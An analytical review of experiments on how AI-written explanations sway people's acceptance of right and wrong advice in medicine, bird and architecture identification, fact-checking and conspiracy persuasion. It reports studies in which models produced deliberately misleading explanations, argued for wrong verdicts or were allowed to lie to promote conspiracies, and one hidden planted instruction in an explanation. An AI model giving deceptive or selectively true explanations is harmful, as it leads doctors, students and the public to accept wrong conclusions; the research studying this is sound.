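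The condition with no explanation is a partial control, because other participants judged similar films without the text. Those films had no explanation ratings of their own, so the researchers sorted them by the average rating of the explanations shown with them in the other conditions. It is still reasonable to conclude that the texts swayed people on films where the advice was wrong and the text fairly accurate. It is less clear that the texts' accuracy was the reason, because people also readily agreed with poor texts. A cleaner test would randomly assign participants an accurate or an inaccurate text for the same film and the same advice.

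The experiment also used only 80 films. Just 24 had wrong advice, and explanations of wrong advice tended to be rated much lower than those of right advice. Kayser and colleagues divided explanations into "high" and "low" at the median. If they used one median for all 80 films, probably fewer than a dozen films supplied the misleading cases. The films also differed from one another far more than the participants did (variance 0.295 against 0.059 in the full model). Recruiting more doctors would not solve this, so the experiment would need more films.

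"High" also means only above the median here. The ratings were spread over the whole scale, so a text just above the median could contain many errors and still count as accurate, while an almost identical text just below it would count as inaccurate. This affects the comparisons between the four groups more than the regression, which used the full range of ratings.

The ratings also partly measure how well the explanation fits the advice, so when the advice is wrong, a high rating partly means that the explanation supported the wrong label well. Such explanations very likely mislead some people.

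Participants' beliefs about the four systems complicate the comparison between text and heat maps. They thought they were using different AIs and considered the one with text more accurate. They may have agreed with it more because of that general impression, regardless of what the text said about a particular X-ray.

Finally, the experiment used a small system from 2024 that wrote in the style of radiology reports. Today's general-purpose models are more capable and can write longer, more fluent explanations, which could be more persuasive or give a careful reader more to check.

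### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that text makes people more likely to follow advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations improved their decisions by getting them to follow the advice more often, not by helping them override its errors. The experiment did not deliberately vary the accuracy of the explanations, so it can't test the matching effect.

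In the closest follow-up, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also had three specialists rate the explanations and also separated right advice from wrong. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one of its experiments, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten. Everyone who took part saw its label and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. Xu and colleagues measured how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

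| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text had the largest effect in both directions. With right advice and low-quality explanations, it also raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps and 9.2 points more than similar images. This resembles the chest X-ray result, in which people followed poor texts more than poor heat maps. However, "quality" here combined correctness with how informative the explanation was. The texts rarely contained invented signs of disease. More often, they applied real criteria, such as an irregular border, to marks where the feature was partial or unclear.

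Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease themselves. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the type or quality of the explanation. But without the AI they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much, and a physician who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another would look unaffected. The result is therefore weak support for the researchers' description of the physicians as resilient. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence for the value of expertise.

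Specialists were the participants in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases of varying difficulty, and some of the radiologists had help from GPT-4. It offered a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then worked out how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's, using its top choice where it gave a list:

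| Format | Right advice, correct explanation | Right advice, incorrect explanation | Wrong advice, correct explanation | Wrong advice, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

When the advice was right, radiologists agreed with the AI more often if its explanation was correct in two of the three formats, as the chest X-ray experiment would predict. When the advice was wrong, they instead followed the AI less often if its explanation was correct, in both formats that allow the comparison. These percentages come from very few cases, because the AI was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 in each format, and they include radiologists who would have given the same diagnosis without help. They are too weak to overturn the result of Kayser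 and colleagues, but they don't replicate it.

The same experiment is also evidence against concluding that text alone is generally harmful. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. Better advice may explain part of this advantage, since the AI got 16 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it answered briefly. When Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues kept only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. The radiologists also had more to check, and more knowledge to check it with, than the students and doctors who read the chest X-rays. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, and the radiologists had an average of 13.6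 years' medical experience.

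## Inaccurate explanations of right advice

A false explanation of right advice can lead readers to reject the advice or to learn something false. A doctor who reads that a patient's opacity is in the left lung, and sees that it isn't, may reject a correct diagnosis of pneumonia. A student who misses the mistake will accept the diagnosis but may learn the wrong signs from the explanation. These harms tend to fall on different people, because a reader who notices the error is more likely to reject the advice and less likely to learn anything false.

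In the chest X-ray experiment, inaccurate text raised little doubt about right advice, but the accurate and inaccurate texts accompanied different X-rays. Two other experiments, one on birds and one on buildings, provide further evidence, though only the buildings experiment showed different people accurate and inaccurate texts for the same pictures.

### Naming birds

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people, partly through birding and conservation groups. Each participant identified 12 birds, once before and once after seeing the AI's advice. The explanation was correct for three of the six birds the AI got right and for three of the six it got wrong. Sixty-nine people saw written explanations, and 67 saw sets of three similar photographs.

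Each written description was a single sentence about plumage, mentioning, for example, a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head. A description counted as incorrect if even one detail was wrong, so some of the incorrect descriptions may have been mostly true.

Morrison and colleagues used a short bird identification test to divide participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. The experts averaged 84% on this test, but the main task was harder. Before seeing the advice, experts identified about 47% of the birds correctly and non-experts about 7%.

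The table shows how much higher RAIR and RSR were when the explanation was correct than when it was incorrect. RAIR is the measure for right advice.

| | Text | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR, non-experts | +0.03 (p = .68) | +0.26 (p = .01) |
| RAIR, experts | About 0.06, direction not stated | +0.16 (p = .10) |
| RSR, non-experts | Not significant | Not significant |
| RSR, experts | +0.09 (p = .41) | −0.28 (p < .001) |

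(The 0.06 follows from a combined measure that the paper reports.)

Incorrect text seems to have reduced people's reliance on right advice very little. Incorrect photographs reduced it much more, particularly among non-experts, who were 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the right answer.

The likely reason is that people can see when photographs don't match, even if they know little about birds. When the advice was right but the photographs were incorrect, the three photographs were inconsistent with one another in 90% of cases. For a correctly identified Nashville Warbler, they showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. Readers can also check a sentence that wrongly gives a bird a grey head against the photograph, but they have to think of doing so.

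The effect occurred because the photographs visibly failed to support the advice. They contained no statements, so it didn't come from false claims. A written explanation might have the same effect if its errors were as obvious.

A consistent set of photographs also made wrong advice more persuasive. Experts who had first named the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the species the AI had named.

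### How far to trust the result for text

Morrison and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the correctness of an explanation affects how often people adopt right advice. They base this on a regression in which the effect of correctness differed between experts and non-experts (p = .05), but there seems to be no clear effect in either group. For neutrally worded explanations, correctness raised non-experts' log-odds of adopting right advice by 0.57, which was not significant (p = .29). For experts, the coefficients add up to 0.57 − 1.00 = −0.43, so correct explanations made them slightly less likely to adopt it.

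The regression and the table also give different results for experts who saw photographs. The effect of correctness on their RAIR is almost exactly zero in the regression but 0.16 in the direct comparison. The finding for non-experts who saw photographs is better supported because it appears in both analyses.

False text may still do harm. Only 28 non-experts saw text, and each saw three birds with right advice and an incorrect explanation. Those 84 decisions are too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

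Non-experts' final accuracy suggests such a loss. Across right and wrong advice, they identified 48.8% of birds when the text was correct and 42.9% when it was incorrect. Copying the AI every time would have given 50%. They could rarely name a bird unaided, so most of this gap probably comes from the half of the birds on which the AI was right, where it could be as large as 12 points. That is hard to reconcile with a RAIR difference of 0.03, although RAIR leaves out the birds that participants had right from the start. With photographs, the drop in accuracy was larger, from 49.3% to 36.7%.

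However, the birds with incorrect explanations may have been harder. Morrison and colleagues chose different birds for each combination of advice and explanation, and a later paper on the same experiment suggests this mattered. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) looked separately at people who say they take in words more easily than pictures. With text explanations, these participants were right on 63.5% of birds when the explanations were correct and 51.0% when they were incorrect, a gap of 12.5 points. But about two-thirds of that gap existed before they saw any advice, when they were right on 43.8% of the first set of birds and 35.4% of the second.

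The later paper reports stronger results overall. Correct explanations raised RAIR (p < .001), more so for non-experts than for experts, and lowered RSR (p = .001). The participants are the same 136 people, so this is not an independent confirmation. The analysis also pools text with photographs and does not let the effect of correctness differ between them, so the photographs could be producing most of the effect.

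Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some used "might be" and "appears to be", and some used neither. Tone had no detectable effect on RAIR or RSR, and it didn't change the effect of an incorrect explanation. Thirty-one participants wanted the wording to reflect how confident the AI was, and one wanted cautious wording whenever a description was so generic that it would fit many birds.

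### The role of expertise

Non-experts switched to right advice more often than experts, who were better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. Experts' final accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points above the AI's 50%, and they still beat the AI when the explanations were incorrect, while non-experts never beat it.

A non-expert who can't name the bird has little besides the explanation to judge the advice by, and may reject right advice if the explanation looks wrong. An expert can often recognise the species once the AI has suggested it, whatever the explanation looks like. This would explain why incorrect photographs lowered non-experts' RAIR more than experts'.

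The experiment provides almost no evidence about non-experts' ability to resist wrong advice. In the text group, only 21 of their 336 first answers were right, so only about ten right answers can have been followed by wrong advice. RSR for non-experts is based on those few cases.

### Naming architectural styles

Spitzer and colleagues avoided two of these problems by using only correct AI advice and randomly assigning participants to see accurate or inaccurate explanations of it. The 160 American participants, recruited online, had to choose between three architectural styles, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

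Everyone first read a short, accurate description of the three styles and classified six buildings alone. They then classified 12 more in four groups of 40 people. One group had no AI, one had only its advice, one had advice with accurate explanations, and one had advice with inaccurate explanations. Finally, everyone classified another six buildings without help. The study took about 15 minutes.

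GPT-4o's explanations were at most three sentences long. To get inaccurate ones, Spitzer and colleagues told the model that they were studying how false explanations mislead people, and asked it to justify its answer misleadingly with real elements of the picture. These explanations cited features of the wrong style, and the researchers made sure that nobody could detect the error just by looking at the building. To detect it, participants had to know something about the styles or reopen the descriptions, which were one click away during the main task.

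These explanations were therefore harder to recognize as false than one that mentions a catheter absent from the X-ray. They were also more thoroughly wrong than most inaccurate explanations a model produces by accident, and participants in that group saw only such explanations for 12 consecutive buildings.

The first column of this table follows from the gains that the paper reports.

| Group | Alone, before | Main task | Alone, after | Gain |
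|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and accurate explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.8 |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 |
| Advice and inaccurate explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 |
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |

Because the advice was always right, accuracy in the main task is also the rate at which people accepted the advice. They rejected 7.5% of it when the explanations were accurate and 14.0% when they were inaccurate. The difference is statistically significant (p = .021), so inaccurate explanations do lead people to reject some good advice, though the increase is less than one building in 12.

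Inaccurate explanations lowered acceptance by a non-significant 1.9 points compared with advice alone (p = .293). Acceptance rose more with accurate explanations than it fell with inaccurate ones, so the gap between them looks more like a benefit of accurate explanations than a harm from inaccurate ones. The experiment is too small to settle this, since the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of inaccurate explanations from roughly 9 points below advice alone to 5 points above it.

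The false explanations appear to have had little effect on participants' trust in the AI. On a scale from 0 to 100%, average trust was 48.8% with accurate explanations, 47.1% with inaccurate ones and 44.7% with advice only. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations raise trust whether or not they are correct, but they report no significance test for these small differences. The group that had no AI also gave a rating of 46.3%, which is higher than the rating with advice only.

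The false explanations may still have made the task more demanding. People who saw them gave it an average demand rating of 33.6%, close to the 35.4% from people who had no AI, while the other two groups gave ratings of about 28%. Perhaps some people who saw the false explanations noticed that the reasons didn't fit the label and had to work out how to interpret the mismatch.

### The claimed misinformation effect

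Spitzer and colleagues were mainly interested in how people performed once the AI was gone. They argue that false explanations of right advice have a "misinformation effect", in which people absorb the false reasons and then do worse on their own. The term comes from memory research, where Elizabeth Loftus and others showed that misleading information after an event can distort what people remember of it.

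The direct evidence comes from the final test, in which people who had seen inaccurate explanations scored 63.3% and people who had seen accurate ones scored 72.5% (p = .085). The 2024 preprint reports this difference as significant and the hypothesis as supported. The version published in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* in November 2025 describes it as a trend and states that the data don't support the hypothesis, although its abstract still reports the misinformation effect as a finding.

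The p-value of .085 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only harm. That choice is defensible because Spitzer and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. But they compared the group with three others, and their correction for multiple comparisons appears to allow for only two. Correcting for all three would raise the p-value to about .13, making the evidence of harm weaker still.

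The starting scores weaken the claim further. The group with accurate explanations was already 6.7 points ahead before anyone had seen the AI. Chance could easily produce a lead that size, but it still makes up most of the 9.2-point difference at the end. The two groups' improvement differed by only 2.5 points. The starting score is noisy because it is based on six buildings, so subtracting it probably corrects too much, and the best estimate lies somewhere between 2.5 and 9.2 points.

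The comparison with advice alone matters more for the claim, since misinformation ought to leave people worse off than no information. On the final test, the group given inaccurate explanations scored 2.1 points lower than the group given only advice (p = .356). The confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower to 9 points higher, so the experiment can't rule out either substantial harm or a modest benefit.

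People who saw false explanations also did better afterwards than people who had no AI, by 11.7 points (p = .025) in a regression that adjusted for trust, task load and similar factors. The simplest explanation is that they learned from the labels, since twelve buildings labelled with the right style are decent worked examples even if the reasons given are false. Surprisingly, the group with accurate explanations improved by exactly the same amount as the group with advice only.

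Spitzer and colleagues also point to the fall in accuracy between the main task and the final test, which was 22.7 points after inaccurate explanations, 22.5 after advice only, 20.0 after accurate explanations and 9.6 for people who never had the AI. They interpret the largest fall as damage to what people retained. But during the main task nearly everyone copied the right answer from the screen, so taking it away would lower accuracy even if nobody had forgotten or mislearned anything. The fall after inaccurate explanations is also practically the same as the fall after advice only.

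### Knowing the style and knowing why

What participants wrote provides better evidence of harm. At the end, they had to describe each style in their own words, and ChatGPT scored their answers against the correct descriptions. Its scores agreed fairly well with two human raters' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.755, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Group | Average score for descriptions |
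|---|---|
| Advice only | 62.4% |
| Advice and accurate explanations | 60.0% |
| No AI | 57.2% |
| Advice and inaccurate explanations | 54.6% |

People who had seen inaccurate explanations wrote worse descriptions than people who had seen only the labels (p = .046). They also scored lower than people who had seen accurate explanations (p = .104) and people who had no AI (p = .241), but these differences were not significant.

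This pattern would be expected if people absorbed some of the false reasons. They had read a correct description of Art Nouveau at the start, then saw up to four Art Nouveau buildings whose explanations pointed to features of another style. They could still learn from the labels what such buildings look like as a whole, while becoming confused about which features define the style. They would then classify the next building about as well as anyone else but explain their choice badly.

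The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Only one of the three comparisons was significant, again in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .09. Accurate explanations also did not produce better descriptions than labels alone, which is odd. If people had been learning their reasons from the AI's text, accurate text should have helped.

The test came immediately after the task, so it can't show whether any confusion lasts. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that longer exposure could entrench the confusion. It would also give people more chances to notice that the reasons don't fit, particularly if true and false explanations were mixed, as they usually are in practice.

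### What a false explanation costs

How much a false explanation reduces acceptance of right advice depends on what it is compared with. In the buildings experiment, people accepted about 93 out of 100 pieces of right advice with a true explanation, 88 with none and 86 with a false one. A developer might therefore gain six or seven acceptances per 100 by correcting a false explanation, but only two, or none, by deleting it.

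These figures come from people who knew little about architecture and had no easy way to spot the errors. People who can check the explanations will probably reject right advice more often when the explanation is wrong. Results from the radiologists who worked with GPT-4 give some support for this, since incorrect explanations lowered their agreement with right advice in two of the three formats.

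Logic puzzles are another task in which a reader can in principle check each step. According to Spitzer and colleagues, a logic-puzzle experiment by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, *Explanations Considered Harmful* (2024), found that explanations that did not fit the advice misled people and made their reliance on the AI less appropriate.

On present evidence, people are slightly less likely to accept right advice when its written explanation is false, and the effect is probably larger among readers who can recognise the error. The harm to learning is less certain. No experiment here shows that false explanations make people worse at the task than the answer alone would, but weak evidence suggests that they make people worse at explaining it. That would matter most to a medical student, who has to learn both to recognise pneumonia and to justify the diagnosis to someone else.

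## Convincing explanations of wrong advice

An explanation can also lead people to accept wrong advice. The woman whose collapsed lung the AI labels "pneumonia" can illustrate the three main ways this happens. The explanation can be true but selective, describing her opacity but omitting the raised diaphragm that points to a collapse. It can be false but plausible, for example by inventing air-filled airways running through the opacity, which radiologists associate with pneumonia. Or it can seem well supported because it cites a textbook or is simply long, which may reassure a doctor who never examines the content.

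Few experiments have isolated the effect of factual accuracy by showing people the same wrong advice with a true explanation and with a false one. Most compare wrong advice with and without an explanation, or compare wrong advice with right advice.

### An early warning from fact-checking

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) described the problem early in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages per claim, and another saw a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

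| Help | All claims | Claims where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Claims where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

On average, people judged claims as accurately with ChatGPT's explanations as with the passages, and they needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation judged only 35% of claims correctly, which is worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, so the 35% figure comes from roughly 70 judgements by 16 people.

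Si and colleagues sorted the explanations only by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right and did not score the reasoning. The 35% therefore covers wrong verdicts with true reasons, false reasons or both. They also had no group that saw the verdict without its reasons, so the verdict alone might have caused the whole drop from 49%. Later researchers have compared explanations with bare verdicts and found that adding an explanation often makes a verdict more persuasive. They have done much less to establish whether the explanation's truth matters.

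### True but selective content

True statements can't prove a false conclusion, so when an accurate explanation accompanies wrong advice, the advice doesn't follow from the explanation. Readers accept the advice if they don't notice this.

One of Si and colleagues' examples comes from a group that saw arguments for and against each claim. The claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time for wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's argument in favour correctly gave his years with the New York Yankees and his number of wins, then repeated the wrong advice that he ranked third. Everything else in the argument was true, but none of it bore on his rank. Some participants believed the argument.

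An accurate explanation can also expose wrong advice. ChatGPT rejected a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One reader remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. When an accurate explanation doesn't contradict the wrong advice, it can lead people to accept that advice, as the chest X-ray experiment suggested.

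*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) offers some further evidence from an experiment on student dropout. Participants predicted from a student's grades, debts and family background whether the student would finish university, first on their own and again after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants also saw a text describing how much each item in the student's record had counted towards the suggestion. These items were real data, so the text's facts about the student were presumably accurate even when the prediction was wrong, but Spillner and colleagues did not vary or measure the text's accuracy.

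The table shows how often people who read the text gave up their first answer when the AI disagreed with it.

| Participants | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Earlier experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The newcomers had a RAIR of about 77% and an RSR of only 27%, so the text persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced users were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they rejected about half of the right advice that could have corrected them.

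Experience may not protect people in general. When Spillner and colleagues presented the same kind of information as a bar chart, experienced users switched to wrong advice more often (59.0%) than to right advice (53.0%). The comparison between newcomers and experienced users is also exploratory. In a regression, experience seemed to weaken the text's effect on switching. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 for newcomers and by about 1.8 for experienced users. However, the researchers collected the text data in a later round than the no-explanation data and used a different AI model, so some of the increase in switching may have another cause.

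People may also read little of the text. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of those tested missed it. In all of those cases the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. Still, if many people only glanced at the explanations, the presence of an explanation may have persuaded them more than the facts in it.

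### False content that reads well

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether an AI's wrong verdict misleads people more when it comes with an explanation. Participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. The verdict was wrong about half the time. Of the 589 participants, 289 saw only the verdict and 300 also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Danry and colleagues call an explanation "deceptive" if it argues for the wrong verdict. For example, to support a false headline that the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

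Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding explanations raised it by another 0.32 points (p = .009). Explanations of wrong verdicts also reduced belief in true headlines more than the verdicts alone did. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

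Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones. False reasons aren't necessarily more persuasive, though, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can raise that rating by only 0.5 after an honest explanation but can lower it by 3.5 after a deceptive one.

The experiment is sometimes described as having 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings. Those figures come from the preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), in which about half of the participants judged trivia instead of headlines. For trivia, wrong verdicts had a strong effect, but explanations did not significantly add to it (p = .94 for false statements and p = .19 for true ones). Black boxes in planes are orange, but the preprint's sample trivia item lists "The black box in a plane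 is black" as true and the explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive, which casts some doubt on the trivia data.

#### Logical validity

The finding on logical validity is more informative about why the explanations worked. Danry and colleagues broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion, and counted it as valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was true. This is a strict form of coherence with the advice. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less with invalid explanations than with valid ones (p = .02). Explanations added about that much to the effect of the verdict on average, so an invalid explanation of a false headline seems to have had little more effect than the verdict alone. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference (p = .13).

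A valid argument for a wrong verdict must contain at least one false statement, because true premises can't lead validly to a false conclusion. The explanations that best promoted false headlines were valid, so they must have been inaccurate. Invalid explanations could be true or false. This casts some doubt on the idea that accurate explanations are the most misleading, at least for claims that readers can't check on the spot. A doctor can check an X-ray for a catheter that an explanation invented, but few people reading about a bus tour know whether it is real.

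Danry and colleagues checked the truth of the explanations when they selected them, but their main comparisons are between right and wrong verdicts and between valid and invalid reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of factual accuracy. In a further analysis, they had GPT-4 estimate how likely people were to see each statement as true and how likely they were to see it as supporting the verdict. Belief in false headlines rose with the estimated support but had no significant relationship with the estimated truthfulness. Both estimates are GPT-4's guesses about plausibility and don't directly measure accuracy.

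#### Arguments in conversation

More recent experiments let participants argue with the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model that had been told which answer to defend. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat these last two rates as equivalent.

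Conversations were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, a comparison the fact-checking experiment did not include. Defending the truth gave models an advantage only if the participant was already confident. Jones and colleagues varied whether the answer was right, but not whether the statements supporting it were true.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the researchers allowed the model to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. Costello and colleagues conclude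 that a model held to the truth is less effective at promoting conspiracies. If so, some of the persuasion comes from false content, which a model limited to true statements cannot use. But conspiracy theories are very different from diagnoses, and the experiments measured belief instead of decisions.

### Length and citations as signs of support

People often judge an explanation by features that are easier to assess than its truth, such as length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In the experiments that varied length, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones, or a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

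Long explanations raised people's confidence more than short ones, and short ones raised it more than the single sentence, but the added length did not help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, as Kayser and colleagues did for their X-ray classifier; guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the evidence favours no real difference between the two. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 or higher in the same kind of test, so they contained information about correctness that the explanations did not convey.

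Steyvers and colleagues neither measured nor varied the factual accuracy of the explanations. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so length isn't purely a sign of support. Longer explanations aren't always more convincing, either. When Danry and colleagues' AI wrongly called a true headline false, people resisted its verdict more if the explanation was longer, perhaps because it gave them more to disagree with.

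Citations suggest that the reader could check the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment in which 4,927 American adults read AI-generated search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. References increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and invented or broken references had the same effect as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations.

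These two experiments come closer than most to manipulating accuracy, but they varied the accuracy or relevance of the references, and the answers could be right or wrong for other reasons. They also measured trust rather than reliance, so neither shows that a citation leads anyone to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

### The physician study

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this question. The researchers built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question from the passages it finds, and shows the passages it cites. They then recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, each of whom answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

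For each question, the physician first answered alone. CORA's answer then appeared with its cited passages, and the physician marked each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The passages appeared without the names of their source guidelines or textbook, so a source's reputation could not influence the physician.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA. But the paper's counts imply that CORA was right on 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by copying it every time. No control group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

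Chanda and colleagues then calculated RAIR and RSR separately according to whether the physician had judged at least one passage to support CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

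Physicians were more than twice as likely to adopt right advice when they saw support for it. When they saw support for wrong advice, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw none.

#### What the citation figures mean

The figures for wrong advice are based on 48 decisions. The 35% comes from 23 of them and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The interval for the 92% is 79% to 100%. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

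The study does not establish that the citations caused the gap, because the researchers did not randomly assign physicians to see supportive citations, unsupportive citations or none. "Support" was each physician's own opinion, given after seeing CORA's answer. Suppose two physicians initially disagree with the same wrong answer. One half suspects that CORA might be right, reads the passage as confirming it, and switches. The other is sure of the original answer, finds the passage irrelevant, and doesn't switch. The table would show an association between support and switching even if the passage had influenced neither of them. The abstract nevertheless says that perceived support "increased" adoption, although Chanda and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the estimates are observational.

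Independent experts did not check whether the passages really supported the answers. The physicians often disagreed about individual passages, though less about whether a question had any supporting passage. For wrong advice, Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could have supported the answer. That is right if support means proof, but a passage can be real evidence for a conclusion that turns out to be false, just as the woman's opacity is evidence for pneumonia. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage was often about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would settle the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice this.

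This makes the study partly about selective truth. The passages came from guidelines and a textbook, so they were probably accurate, but the researchers assumed their accuracy and did not vary it. Physicians also had to read and rate every passage before they could continue, whereas the mere presence of a link could reassure Li and Aral's participants. If the passages did mislead physicians, reading and rating them was not enough to prevent it.

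Physicians still had reason to give weight to support. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) where the physician saw none. But this check identified only about half of the wrong advice, since physicians found no support in 25 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted their right answer. Chanda and colleagues call this problem "grounding miscalibration", meaning that an answer's apparent support doesn't reliably indicate whether it is correct. They attribute it to citations making wrong answers look well founded. However, no group saw CORA's answers alone, so they can't rule out that physicians would have given up just as many right answers without citations.

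Chanda and colleagues propose the experiment that would settle this question. It would pair right and wrong recommendations with passages that support them, passages that only share their subject, passages that contradict them, or no passages. The researchers would also need to choose questions that the AI often gets wrong, since 736 decisions with a fairly accurate system included only 48 in which a physician who had the right answer received wrong advice.

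## Whether readers notice and can check errors

An AI's explanation for a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia might mention a catheter that isn't in the X-ray. This mistake can keep a doctor from accepting the diagnosis only if the doctor suspects that the text might be wrong, compares it with the X-ray, sees that there is no catheter, and then takes the mistake as a reason to doubt the diagnosis. If any of these steps fails, the false explanation may persuade the doctor as much as a true one would.

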